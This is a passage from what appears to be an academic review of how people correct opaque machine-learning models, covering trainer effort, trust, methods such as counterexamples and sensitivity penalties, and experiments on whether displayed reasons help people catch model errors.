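In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues tested what happens when correcting an error takes more work. Their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared these figures by hand to control the errors. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. Accepting a figure took no extra work in either group.

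People who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. The requirement may have discouraged people from objecting when they were unsure. It may also have prevented some mistaken rejections, because anyone who looked up the right figure could find that the suggestion was correct.

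Accepting an error harms training more than raising a false alarm, because a false alarm at least flags the case for a second look. But each successful correction in this group included the right figure, which is more useful for training a model than the word "incorrect".

The researchers offered some participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but this had no consistent effect. Many of the errors that participants missed may have been too difficult for them. They caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. People who were skeptical of AI were more accurate overall but also raised more false alarms.

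These participants saw suggestions without reasons, so the experiment can't show whether reasons would have led to more corrections. A reason that cited the relevant reporting rule might have helped people find the hard errors, or it might have made a wrong figure look well supported. The difference in effort between accepting and correcting probably still applies to hybrid systems. People can accept a list of reasons with one click but have to think to correct it, and they are likely to object less often when objecting takes more work.

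Beck and colleagues suggest that one group flag errors and another correct them, so that nobody can save effort by approving a suggestion. A hybrid system could divide the work this way, but the second group would have to read each flagged case from the beginning.

### Frustration and trust

Trainers may also stop because the work annoys them or because they lose trust in the model. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, ran two experiments, each with 180 people who reviewed 20 emails that a model had sorted into hockey and baseball. Some saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Some could correct the labels, some could name the words the model should use, and others couldn't respond.

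The first experiment used a weak model that was right about 76% of the time. The table shows the share of people in each group of about 30 who agreed that they would feel frustrated using the model.

| | No way to respond | Could correct labels | Could name important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons shown | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Reasons shown | 73% | 62% | 48% |

People were most frustrated when they saw reasons but couldn't respond to them. Letting people respond helped, but those who saw reasons and could name better words were still about as frustrated as those who had neither reasons nor a way to respond. People who gave feedback without seeing reasons were the least frustrated. The highlighted words probably made the model's faults more obvious, which helps people correct them but is unpleasant to watch.

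People were less frustrated when they worked with a stronger model that was about 95% accurate. But asking them to pick out important words without showing them the model's choices reduced their trust. So a builder who wants detailed corrections has some reason to show explanations, even if they don't make the work more pleasant.

People in both experiments generally expected the model to improve, even if they had given it no feedback. This could lead people to give less feedback, because someone who thinks a model will learn from its mistakes anyway has less reason to correct them.

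Correcting a model can make people think less of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan had 153 people review 90 photographs in which a simulated system had marked human faces. One group only said whether each result was right. The other also corrected the boxes around the faces and believed the system was learning from this. The people who made corrections trusted the system less and rated it as less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% during the session. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better after working to correct them.

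Their later paper, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, makes this effect look weaker. It tested the effect of correcting the system separately from the effect of believing that it was learning. Among 107 people, including some from the original experiment, neither factor significantly changed trust or estimates of accuracy, but people who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time. In two further experiments, people corrected the words behind a text classifier's predictions, which is closer to what they would do in a hybrid system, and their trust did not fall.

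The skeptics in the emissions experiment made more corrections than other people, so less trust doesn't necessarily mean less feedback. But a trainer who decides that a model is hopeless may stop giving feedback. Neither Smith-Renner and colleagues nor Honeycutt and colleagues could observe this, because they set the number of items in advance.

### What a richer correction has to teach

More detailed corrections teach the model more but take longer, so a trainer makes fewer of them. In an invented example, a model is wrong on one item in five and a trainer needs 30 seconds to judge each item. A trainer who only flags errors, and catches 80% of them, judges 120 items an hour and flags about 19 errors.

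Now the system shows reasons, which take 15 seconds to read, and each correction takes another 60 seconds. The extra work also lowers the share of errors caught to 70%. The average time per item is then

30 + 15 + (0.2 × 0.7 × 60) = 53.4 seconds

In the hour, the trainer gets through 67 items and makes about nine corrections. For that hour to be as useful as an hour of flagging, each correction has to teach the model about twice as much as a flag does.

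Some corrections may well improve a model with less work from the trainer. In the EluciDebug study, people who were shown reasons improved the classifier about twice as much per action, and Chen and colleagues estimated that editing rules was faster than labeling, at least for people who had a good rule to copy. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) reports that TAMER agents needed significantly less feedback if they first learned from a demonstration, but that count doesn't include the work of giving the demonstration. Reading reasons can also be slow and tiring, and Ghai and colleagues list added mental workload among the drawbacks of showing them.

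The reading time matters because the trainer spends it on every item, including those with nothing to correct. If the system in the example showed reasons only after the trainer had flagged an error, the trainer would make about 12 corrections an hour instead of nine, and the model would have to learn only about 1.5 times as much from each correction as from a flag. But the trainer would then never see the reasons behind predictions that looked right, and so would miss faults like the asthma rule.

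Each error also takes longer to find as the model improves. If the model in the example were wrong on only one item in 50, a trainer who read the reasons for every item would make about one correction an hour.

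## How a correction changes the opaque model

Feedback from trainers is useful only if it changes the opaque model, and Premise 4 holds that it does so in the way they intended. A correction can take the form of a changed label, new training examples, a penalty during training, an edit to a concept, or a rule applied to the model's output. Changing labels is the simplest method, but it works worst on the flaws that are hardest for people to find without being given reasons.

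### A flaw that labels cannot fix

A network learns from a changed label the same way it learns from any other label. The training program computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A trainer can correct a wrong prediction this way, but has no label to change when a prediction is right for a bad reason.

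A small invented example shows the difficulty. Each item has two features. The first, x₁, is either +1 or −1, and the correct label always equals x₁. The second, x₂, is an artifact, a pattern in the data that has nothing to do with the task, such as a stamp that one hospital prints on its X-rays. In the training data, x₂ always equals 2x₁. A linear model computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. For the scores to match the labels exactly, w₁ + 2w₂ has to equal 1. Many pairs of weights meet this condition, including (1, 0), which ignores the artifact, and (0, 0.5), which uses nothing else. Training usually favors small weights, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is (0.2, 0.4). When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 2, the real feature contributes 0.2 to the score and the artifact contributes 0.8. The model therefore draws 80% of its score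 from the artifact.

The model is right on every training item. But if someone uses it on data where x₂ is +2 or −2 at random, the artifact has the opposite sign from the label half the time. In those cases, an item with the label +1 gets a score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model gets it wrong. Accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing.

More labels from the same source can't reveal this, because the model already predicts all of them correctly. Changing the labels wouldn't help either, because as long as x₂ is twice x₁ in every item, the smallest weights that best fit any labels keep the same 20/80 split. Only an item in which x₂ isn't twice x₁ would separate the two features, and the data contain none. The pneumonia records had the same gap, since they included no asthmatic patients whom doctors had treated at home.

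### Making the missing examples

If the data contain no such item, the system can make one. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced a method called CAIPI that does this:

1. The program selects an unlabeled item, usually one the model is uncertain about, and the model predicts its label.
2. LIME, the local surrogate described earlier, finds the parts of the item that mattered most, and the program displays them.
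3. If the prediction is wrong, the trainer gives the right label. If it is right but some of the displayed parts are irrelevant, the trainer marks those parts.
4. For each marked part, the program makes c copies of the item. It changes the marked part in each copy, for example to a random value, and keeps the label.
5. It adds the item and its copies to the training data and retrains the model.

The copies are called counterexamples. A trainer who marks three words in a message when c is 5 adds 15 of them.

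In the invented example, the trainer might mark x₂ on an item with the values (1, 2) and the label +1. This item requires w₁ + 2w₂ to equal 1, and a copy with the values (1, −2) and the same label requires w₁ − 2w₂ to equal 1. Only the weights (1, 0) meet both conditions, so this one copy removes the artifact completely. However, the random draw could produce +2 again, and that copy would add no information. The chance that every copy is useless is 50% with one copy and about 3% with five.

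CAIPI changes only the data, so it works with any model. But a counterexample can only teach the model that something is irrelevant, and sometimes a trainer wants to teach it more than that. The doctors believed that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Adding copies of asthmatic patients' records with the asthma removed and the outcome unchanged would push the weight on asthma towards zero, but not above it.

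The timing of corrections also matters. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), Teso and Kersting warn that a model's reasons can be arbitrarily bad at the start of training and may confuse the trainer. They suggest showing reasons only after some initial rounds.

### Penalizing sensitivity

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, changed the loss instead of the data. If a network relies on a feature, a slight change in that feature should change its output. Their method penalizes this sensitivity wherever the trainer has marked a feature as irrelevant:

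loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- n numbers the training items, k the possible answers, and j the features of an item.
- yₙₖ is 1 if k is the right answer for item n and 0 if it isn't. ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to that answer.
- Aₙⱼ is 1 if the trainer has marked feature j as irrelevant for item n, and 0 otherwise.
- xₙⱼ is the value of feature j in item n, and ∂/∂xₙⱼ is the rate at which the sum after it changes when that value changes slightly.
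- θᵢ is one of the network's weights.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, the second penalizes wrong reasons, and the third keeps the weights small. If the trainer has marked nothing in an item, the second term is zero for that item, so trainers don't have to annotate everything.

Suppose a network that chooses between two answers gives the right one a probability of 90%, and that brightening one marked pixel by one unit would shift its log-odds by 0.01. The sum of the two log probabilities then changes at a rate of 0.008 per unit of brightness. Squaring that rate and multiplying it by a λ₁ of 1,000, the value Ross and colleagues used in most experiments, adds 0.064 to the loss, compared with 0.105 from the first term.

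Developers normally choose a setting like λ₁ by testing the model on data held back from training. That fails here because the held-back data usually contain the same artifact, so a model scores better by using it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are roughly equal in size. If λ₁ is far too high, the network does no better than guessing.

For the linear model, the sensitivity of the score to x₂ is w₂. A penalty of strength λ therefore raises the coefficient on the artifact's squared weight from 1 to 1 + λ, so training minimizes w₁² + (1 + λ)w₂². The real feature's share of the score becomes (1 + λ)/(5 + λ).

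| λ | Share from x₁ | Share from the artifact | Accuracy when the artifact is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 43% | 57% | 50% |
| 4 | 56% | 44% | 100% |
| 9 | 71% | 29% | 100% |

Accuracy stays the same until λ passes 3, where x₁ begins to outweigh the artifact, and then jumps to 100%. A trainer who watched only accuracy would think the first corrections had failed, although the model was already relying less on the artifact. The trainer could also wrongly conclude from 100% accuracy that the model no longer relied on the artifact. At λ = 9 the model is always right but still takes 29% of its score from the artifact, and it would fail again if the artifact grew to more than 2.5 times its size in training.

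A second artifact can defeat the correction. Suppose the data also contain x₃, which equals 2x₁ in training just as x₂ does, and the trainer marks only x₂. However strong the penalty, the model relies on x₃ instead, which then supplies 80% of the score. The same thing could happen to a doctor who strikes out asthma but leaves wheezing in the records. To correct this, the system would have to display the new reason in the next round, and the trainer would have to notice it.

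Sensitivity measures the effect of slight changes to a feature. Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that it can be close to zero when a network is very confident, even if replacing the whole feature would change the answer.

### Editing concepts and adding rules

Counterexamples and penalties require something in the input that a trainer can mark. A trainer can mark a stamp in the corner of a photograph, but can't use marks to tell the model to ignore an object's color, because the color covers the same pixels as the shape. In a concept bottleneck, color can be a concept with its own score, and the program can apply the penalty to that score instead of to pixels. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) addresses corrections at the concept level for models that combine neural networks with explicit symbols.

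Overriding a concept score changes only one prediction. To change the network itself, the program has to retrain it on the new score. Even then, a corrected concept such as color can still affect predictions through concept leakage, in which another concept's score carries information about it.

It is also possible to leave the model alone. Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, give the example of a bank that used to require borrowers to be over 30 and now accepts those over 26. Its model learned from old decisions, so it still rejects a 28-year-old. Retraining would require new or relabeled data. Their system displays a rule that explains the model's decision, lets the user edit it, and stores the edit. It then handles later applications as follows:

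1. The model makes its prediction, and the program looks for stored edits that apply.
2. If the applicant falls between the old rule and the new one, the program changes the relevant value just enough to cross the old boundary. Here it changes the age from 28 to 31.
3. It runs the model again on the altered application.
4. Under a "soft" constraint, it returns the model's new answer. Under a "hard" constraint, it returns the answer that the user's rule requires.

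The soft version keeps everything else the model has learned. A 28-year-old with large debts may still be rejected because of the debts, but not because of their age. For the pneumonia network, a soft rule could treat asthmatic patients as if they had no asthma, though their records would still mention wheezing.

Daly and colleagues tested the system on four datasets with a simulated user, whose corrections came from a rule learner that had seen all the data. Soft constraints usually did better than hard ones, but not on tic-tac-toe, where fixed rules determine the right answer. But when the model had trained on only 2% of the data, hard constraints did much better and quickly overtook a model that was repeatedly retrained through active learning. The underlying model was a logistic regression, but the method would also work with a neural network because it needs only the model's answers.

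A rule overlay fails a strict reading of premise 4 because the opaque model never changes. Removing the overlay brings the old errors back. This hardly matters for a bank with a new policy, and the change takes effect at once. It matters more if developers later train another model on the opaque model's own predictions.

Another approach is to train a model to output approved reasons along with its answers, as Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun (2025) do in *Augmenting Intelligence*, but a model can learn to output a reason without relying on it.

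### Tests with planted artifacts

The clearest evidence that corrections can change a network comes from datasets in which researchers planted the artifact themselves. Ross and colleagues added a gray square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on these images classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. The same kind of network scored 96% on test images without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and applied the penalty, test accuracy rose back to about 96%.

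Teso and Kersting repeated the test with pictures of clothing and compared the penalty with counterexamples:

| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| One counterexample per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| Three per image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Five per image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

Both methods work well here, and the first counterexample brings most of the gain. But a program made the corrections instead of a person, marking the square in every training image without a mistake. This artifact was also easy to mark because it occupied a small area with nothing else in it.

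A network may need far fewer corrections than that. Ross and colleagues made a set of small colored images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Without corrections, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images made it switch to the top-row rule. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 were enough.

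Teso and Kersting used the same images to show that the effect of corrections depends on the type of model. They corrected two linear classifiers. One tended to spread its weight over many features, and the corrections had little effect on it because it could satisfy them while still using both rules. The other tended to use few features, and it moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections favored.

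Ross and colleagues also tried a method that needs no corrections. They trained one network, marked everything it was most sensitive to as irrelevant, and trained a second network with those marks. On the digits, the second network ignored the squares and recovered normal accuracy. A trainer could compare a few finished models and choose the one with the best reasons, which would take much less work than marking images. However, the method cannot distinguish bad reasons from good ones, and on the digits some later networks began to use the squares again.

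### Leaves on agar

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) corrected a network that relied on an artifact nobody had planted. The network was trained to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves the researchers had infected with a fungus, using hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light than ordinary photographs. Its 99% accuracy seemed suspicious for such a difficult task. Heat maps showed that it recognized infected leaves by the agar, the nutrient gel under them, which reflected light differently when the leaf was infected.

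A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and heat maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers turned this judgment into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a version of the sensitivity penalty. The new heat maps highlighted only the leaves, often at the disease spots, which the first network had mostly ignored.

Those heat maps are weak evidence, because the penalty acts on the same quantities that produce them. In a better test, the researchers replaced the background of the test images with an average color.

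| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average color of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average color of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did better than the uncorrected one when the agar was no longer a useful cue. It still lost 8 to 13 percentage points when the background changed, perhaps because it still relied partly on the agar or because the altered images were unfamiliar. A second network, which used ordinary color images, never completely stopped using the background. Schramowski and colleagues tried different settings without success and suggest that color images contain too little information about the disease.

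A person made the judgment in this experiment, which makes it more realistic than the tests with gray squares. But that one judgment applied to every image, so we can learn little from the result about a trainer who has to decide case by case. The researchers also surveyed 106 people, who watched a simulated classifier improve until it was always right. People didn't trust it if its displayed reasons were wrong, even when its answers were correct. The participants gave no corrections, so the survey measures trust and not learning.

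### Photographs of men and women

An artifact is much harder to correct when it is mixed up with the task. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label the person in a photograph as male or female. Networks often rely on the surroundings for this task. They tried counterexamples, the sensitivity penalty and a combination of the two, in 22 settings. Outlines of the people, which came with the dataset, replaced a trainer's marks.

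The corrections generally moved the networks' heat maps towards the person. On a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, the best setting raised the score from 0.32 to 0.50 but lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 66.1%. Only two of the 22 settings were more accurate than the uncorrected network, and the better of them reached 75.4%, a gain of about two of the 257 test images.

In the setting with the best overlap, the corrections also divided the errors more evenly between women and men, because the network became worse at recognizing men as well as women. Women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0%, and Satriani and colleagues conclude that the corrections made the errors fairer. However, the network made so many more errors overall that misclassified women rose from 13.7% of all test images to 17.6%.

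The corrections may have worked even though accuracy fell. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the surroundings were still useful clues, and a network that ignores them should do worse. A test on photographs with changed backgrounds, like the one with the leaves, would have been more informative. The outlines also included clothing, so these corrections couldn't stop a network from relying on a skirt or a tie.

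Heat maps generally improved more when the program selected images on which the network was right and very confident than when it selected uncertain ones. Active learning does the reverse, and it would also have skipped the asthmatic patients.

Outlining every object perfectly takes a lot of work, and a busy trainer is more likely to click on a few bad spots. *Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance* (Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand, 2026) tested that kind of feedback. During training, the system collects single points where the displayed explanation is irrelevant and uses them to estimate which parts of the image are real evidence. It matched or beat methods that had the complete evidence from the start, and it needed fewer interactions. The expert who supplied the points was again simulated.

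### When wrong corrections work just as well

A model can improve after corrections without learning what they were meant to teach. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) reports this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. Such models often answer from the question alone. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, for example, a model can learn to answer "yellow" without using the picture. To expose this problem, researchers built the VQA-CPv2 dataset, in which the most common answers differ between training and testing.

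Two methods, HINT and SCR, use information from people about which parts of a picture matter, and train the model to be more sensitive to those parts. Both had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 percentage points. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with deliberately wrong information.

| Parts of the picture treated as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
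| The relevant parts | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| The irrelevant parts | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random parts | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random parts, chosen again in every round | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The wrong information worked as well as the right information, and none of the differences between the versions of each method was statistically significant, so the gain must have come from something all the versions had in common. Shrestha and colleagues attribute it to regularization, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%, which suggests that the extra training made the models forget the common answers. Forgetting them helps when the common answers change, but on a similar dataset where they stay the same, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% even with the right information.

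To test this explanation, the researchers added a penalty that used no information about the pictures. It pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. They applied it to just 1% of the training data, and accuracy rose to 48.9%.

The human information had some effect on the models' reasons. When HINT had the right information, the part of the picture that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant parts about 30% of the time, more often than with the wrong information. For SCR the figure was about 20%. But this small improvement did not measurably increase accuracy.

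### Two replies

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) responded with a method that does depend on correct information. It trains a model to answer correctly when it receives only the relevant parts of a picture, to be uncertain when it receives only the irrelevant parts, to be insensitive to the irrelevant parts, and to give each part about as much importance as people do. The method improved accuracy on several datasets, but not when the information was random. So the negative result applies to particular methods, not to every attempt to correct a model's reasons.

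Ying and colleagues also found a link with premise 1. When the model's explanations resembled people's, predictions were more accurate only if the explanations were also faithful. This is what we would expect if corrections work only when they affect what the model actually uses.

They also found that measures of whether a model uses the right parts of a picture did not predict its accuracy on a changed dataset any better than its ordinary accuracy did. An improved heat map, like those in the gender experiment, is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model on changed data.

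In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that the earlier tests were unfair to the corrections. These models work from the objects that another program detects in the photograph, and that program often misses an object or gets it wrong. In the data they examined, the program had correctly detected all the relevant objects for only 30% of the training questions. A correction that directs the model to a cow can't help if the program missed the cow.

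Researchers repaired the training data by adding the missing objects, then tested the models only on questions whose relevant objects were all present. On data with changed answers, *VisFIS* raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%, compared with a rise from 43.2% to 44.1% with unrepaired data and all the questions. HINT and SCR gained less than two percentage points even with the repaired data and the restricted set of questions.

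Reich and Schultz also compared precise corrections with cruder ones that marked any object in roughly the right place. The cruder ones brought *VisFIS* to 66.4%, about two and a half points below the precise ones. This supports the view that the content of a correction matters. To make the precise corrections, though, the researchers had to know exactly which objects were missing, and a trainer usually wouldn't.

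### The control that a fair test needs

A study of corrections should include a model that receives the same number of corrections aimed at the wrong places. If that model improves as much as the properly corrected one, the trainers' knowledge did not contribute to the improvement. The invented example passes this test. With λ at 9, marking the artifact gives an accuracy of 100%. Marking x₁ instead leaves x₁ with about 2% of the score and gives an accuracy of 50%, and marking both features leaves the 20/80 split unchanged.

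The experiment with small colored images also comes close to passing this test, since the rule the corrections moved the models towards depended on what the corrections marked. The leaf and gender experiments mainly compare the corrected network with an uncorrected one, and that comparison can't rule out a general effect of regularization.

Shrestha and colleagues also ask researchers to report training accuracy, because a large drop suggests that a method works by disrupting what the model has learned. This is good advice, but a drop doesn't prove that a correction failed. Training accuracy fell in the clothing test too, and it should fall when a correction removes a shortcut that works on the training data.

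The control has to include real trainers at some point. People changed a model in a few of the experiments described earlier, such as those with the atheism classifier and the editable rules. Pesenti and colleagues had far more participants, but no model learned from the participants' corrections. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a more complete design, in which people give corrective demonstrations to a real robot arm. It compares giving them no guidance beforehand, showing them the robot's current behavior, and showing them an explanation of which feature needs more teaching.

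Real trainers will also make mistakes, and these can do more harm than one might expect. Suppose a trainer marks one feature in each item of the invented example, and the mark falls on the artifact in a share q of the items and on x₁ in the rest. The penalty then holds down both weights, and x₁ outweighs the artifact only if

λ(5q − 4) > 3

λ must be above 3 if the trainer is always right, and above 6 if the trainer is right 90% of the time. At 80% or less, no penalty is strong enough, because the artifact starts with four times the influence of the real feature. The simulated trainers in the tests with gray squares were always right, but Pesenti and colleagues' participants moved some boxes that were already in the right place.

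## Whether reasons help people catch errors or only reassure them

Trainers can only correct the mistakes they notice. Premise 5 is that trainers who see a model's reasons catch errors they would otherwise have missed. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on advice, in which a system recommends an answer, with or without reasons, and a person makes the final decision. Nobody uses those decisions to train a model, so how far the results apply to trainers is a separate question.

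### Trust, agreement and errors caught

People can rely on a model's answer without fully trusting it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a language model's answers and watched 77 people use those answers for quizzes, summaries and travel plans. Some of the people who accepted many of the errors had hesitated and asked the model follow-up questions before using its answer.

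The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the system's. Agreement can rise because people accept more right answers, more wrong ones, or both, so a rise alone doesn't show whether their decisions have improved.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer that one would have avoided alone. Many experimenters use a looser measure and count every wrong answer that people accept. Suppose people accept half of a system's wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, but would have gotten 30% of those same questions wrong without it. The looser measure gives 50%, although the system raised their error rate on those questions by only 20 percentage points.

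*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates two meanings of "appropriate reliance." Under the outcome-graded meaning, people rely on a system appropriately if they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Under the strategy-graded meaning, they do so if they follow the system whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. By this second standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded meaning because nobody knows the outcome when they decide. That makes sense for a single decision, but a trainer who sensibly defers to a better system on every case will never correct it.

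Reasons only reassure trainers when they increase trust or agreement without increasing the share of errors caught. If that is all they do, premise 5 is false, even if trainers like the reasons.

### The break-even point

An experiment can detect reassurance only if it reports people's accuracy separately for the cases the system gets right and the cases it gets wrong, and compares each figure with people's accuracy alone. In this invented example, the questions have yes-or-no answers:

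| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 70% | 70% |
| People with the system's answer and reasons | 85% | 50% |
| Change | +15 points | −20 points |

Whether the reasons raise overall accuracy depends on s, the share of cases the system gets right. They do so if

0.85s + 0.50(1 − s) > 0.70

which means that s has to be above 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. In general, the break-even share is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

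| System right in | People alone | People with reasons | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 70% | 67.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 71% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% | 74.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 81.5% | 90% |

In the last row, people catch only 50% of the system's errors, compared with 70% when they work alone, yet most reports would call this a success because accuracy rises by 11.5 points. People also do worse than the system does by itself, which happens whenever the system is right more than 77% of the time. The drop in error detection may not matter to someone who only wants good decisions, but it is a problem for anyone who needs people to find the system's errors.

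Active learning makes the break-even point harder to reach. Of the three patients in the earlier example, it would select the one with a predicted risk of 51% for labeling. If the model's probabilities are reliable, its answers for similar patients are right about half the time. People given reasons would then be right 67.9% of the time, less often than when they work alone. For cases like the patient at 97%, they would be right 84% of the time.

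The example assumes that people alone do equally well on the cases the system gets right and the cases it gets wrong, but the latter may also be harder for people. If people alone were right 75% of the time where the system is right and 55% where it is wrong, the gain would be 10 points, the loss 5, and the break-even share only 33%. An experimenter therefore needs a separate baseline for each kind of case. Another group should see the system's answer without reasons, since otherwise the experimenter may attribute the answer's effect to the reasons.

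Some experiments can't show whether reasons help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it gave clinicians only correct advice, so its results can't distinguish good judgment from blind agreement.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some people saw its weights while others saw only its prediction. Nearly all the predictions were the same in every version, so only the display could explain a difference in behavior.

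People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its answers. But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow it more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed that model, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed people an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this inflated estimate less than people who couldn't.

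Another apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a known sale price, so the researchers could compare everyone's estimates with the truth. The model was badly wrong about this apartment. People who had no model came closest to the sale price, and people who saw the model's weights did worst. On ordinary apartments, where the model was roughly right, people who had it did better than those without it.

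This probably happened because the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and those who later saw the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some people saw a warning in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, the weights again made people worse at correcting the model, but with it the difference was no longer significant. The warning is a hint rather than a reason, and it works only if the builder can detect unusual cases.

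A pilot for the third experiment exposed a problem with asking people for their own answer first. Participants estimated one apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, and moved on to the next. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights soon gave first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, even though they had not yet seen those predictions. The researchers suspect these participants had learned the weights from earlier apartments. A trainer who works with a simple model for long enough may therefore stop giving independent answers, even if the system always asks for the trainer's answer first.

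The weights did help the researchers find a fault. They could see that the model gave bathrooms too much weight, so they knew what sort of apartment would produce bad predictions. In the pneumonia project, people also found a fault by reading the model itself rather than by reviewing predictions one at a time.

### Reviews and logic questions

When a system is much more accurate than people, anything that makes people agree with it will raise their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in earlier experiments that seemed to favor explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the system alone was right 87.0% of the time.

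They therefore chose systems about as accurate as people and recruited 1,626 participants. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the reviews, participants earned five cents for each right answer and a bonus for scores above 90%, which they couldn't reach by always following the system. The comparison group saw the system's answer and its confidence, a stricter baseline than the answer alone.

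For the reviews, the system was a neural network, and LIME, the local surrogate described earlier, highlighted the words that mattered most to its answer. This is close to what a trainer would see in a hybrid system. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the network 84%. People who saw the network's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either alone. When the words behind the answer were also highlighted, people were right 88% of the time, which is not significantly different. Reasons didn't significantly raise accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written the reasons.

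On the beer reviews and the logic questions, reasons for the system's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall figures combine these two effects. On the book reviews, however, reasons raised accuracy by about 5% when the system was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors made participants wary.

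They also tried to make the reasons less one-sided by highlighting words that supported the opposite answer too when the network's confidence was below its median. The network was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above the median but only 18 of the 25 below it. People agreed with it less on the low-confidence reviews, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. They still had to work out which seven answers were wrong. An active learning program would pick most of its questions from that low-confidence half.

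### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether expertise protects people from bad advice. Clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Everyone also diagnosed two patients without the model as a baseline.

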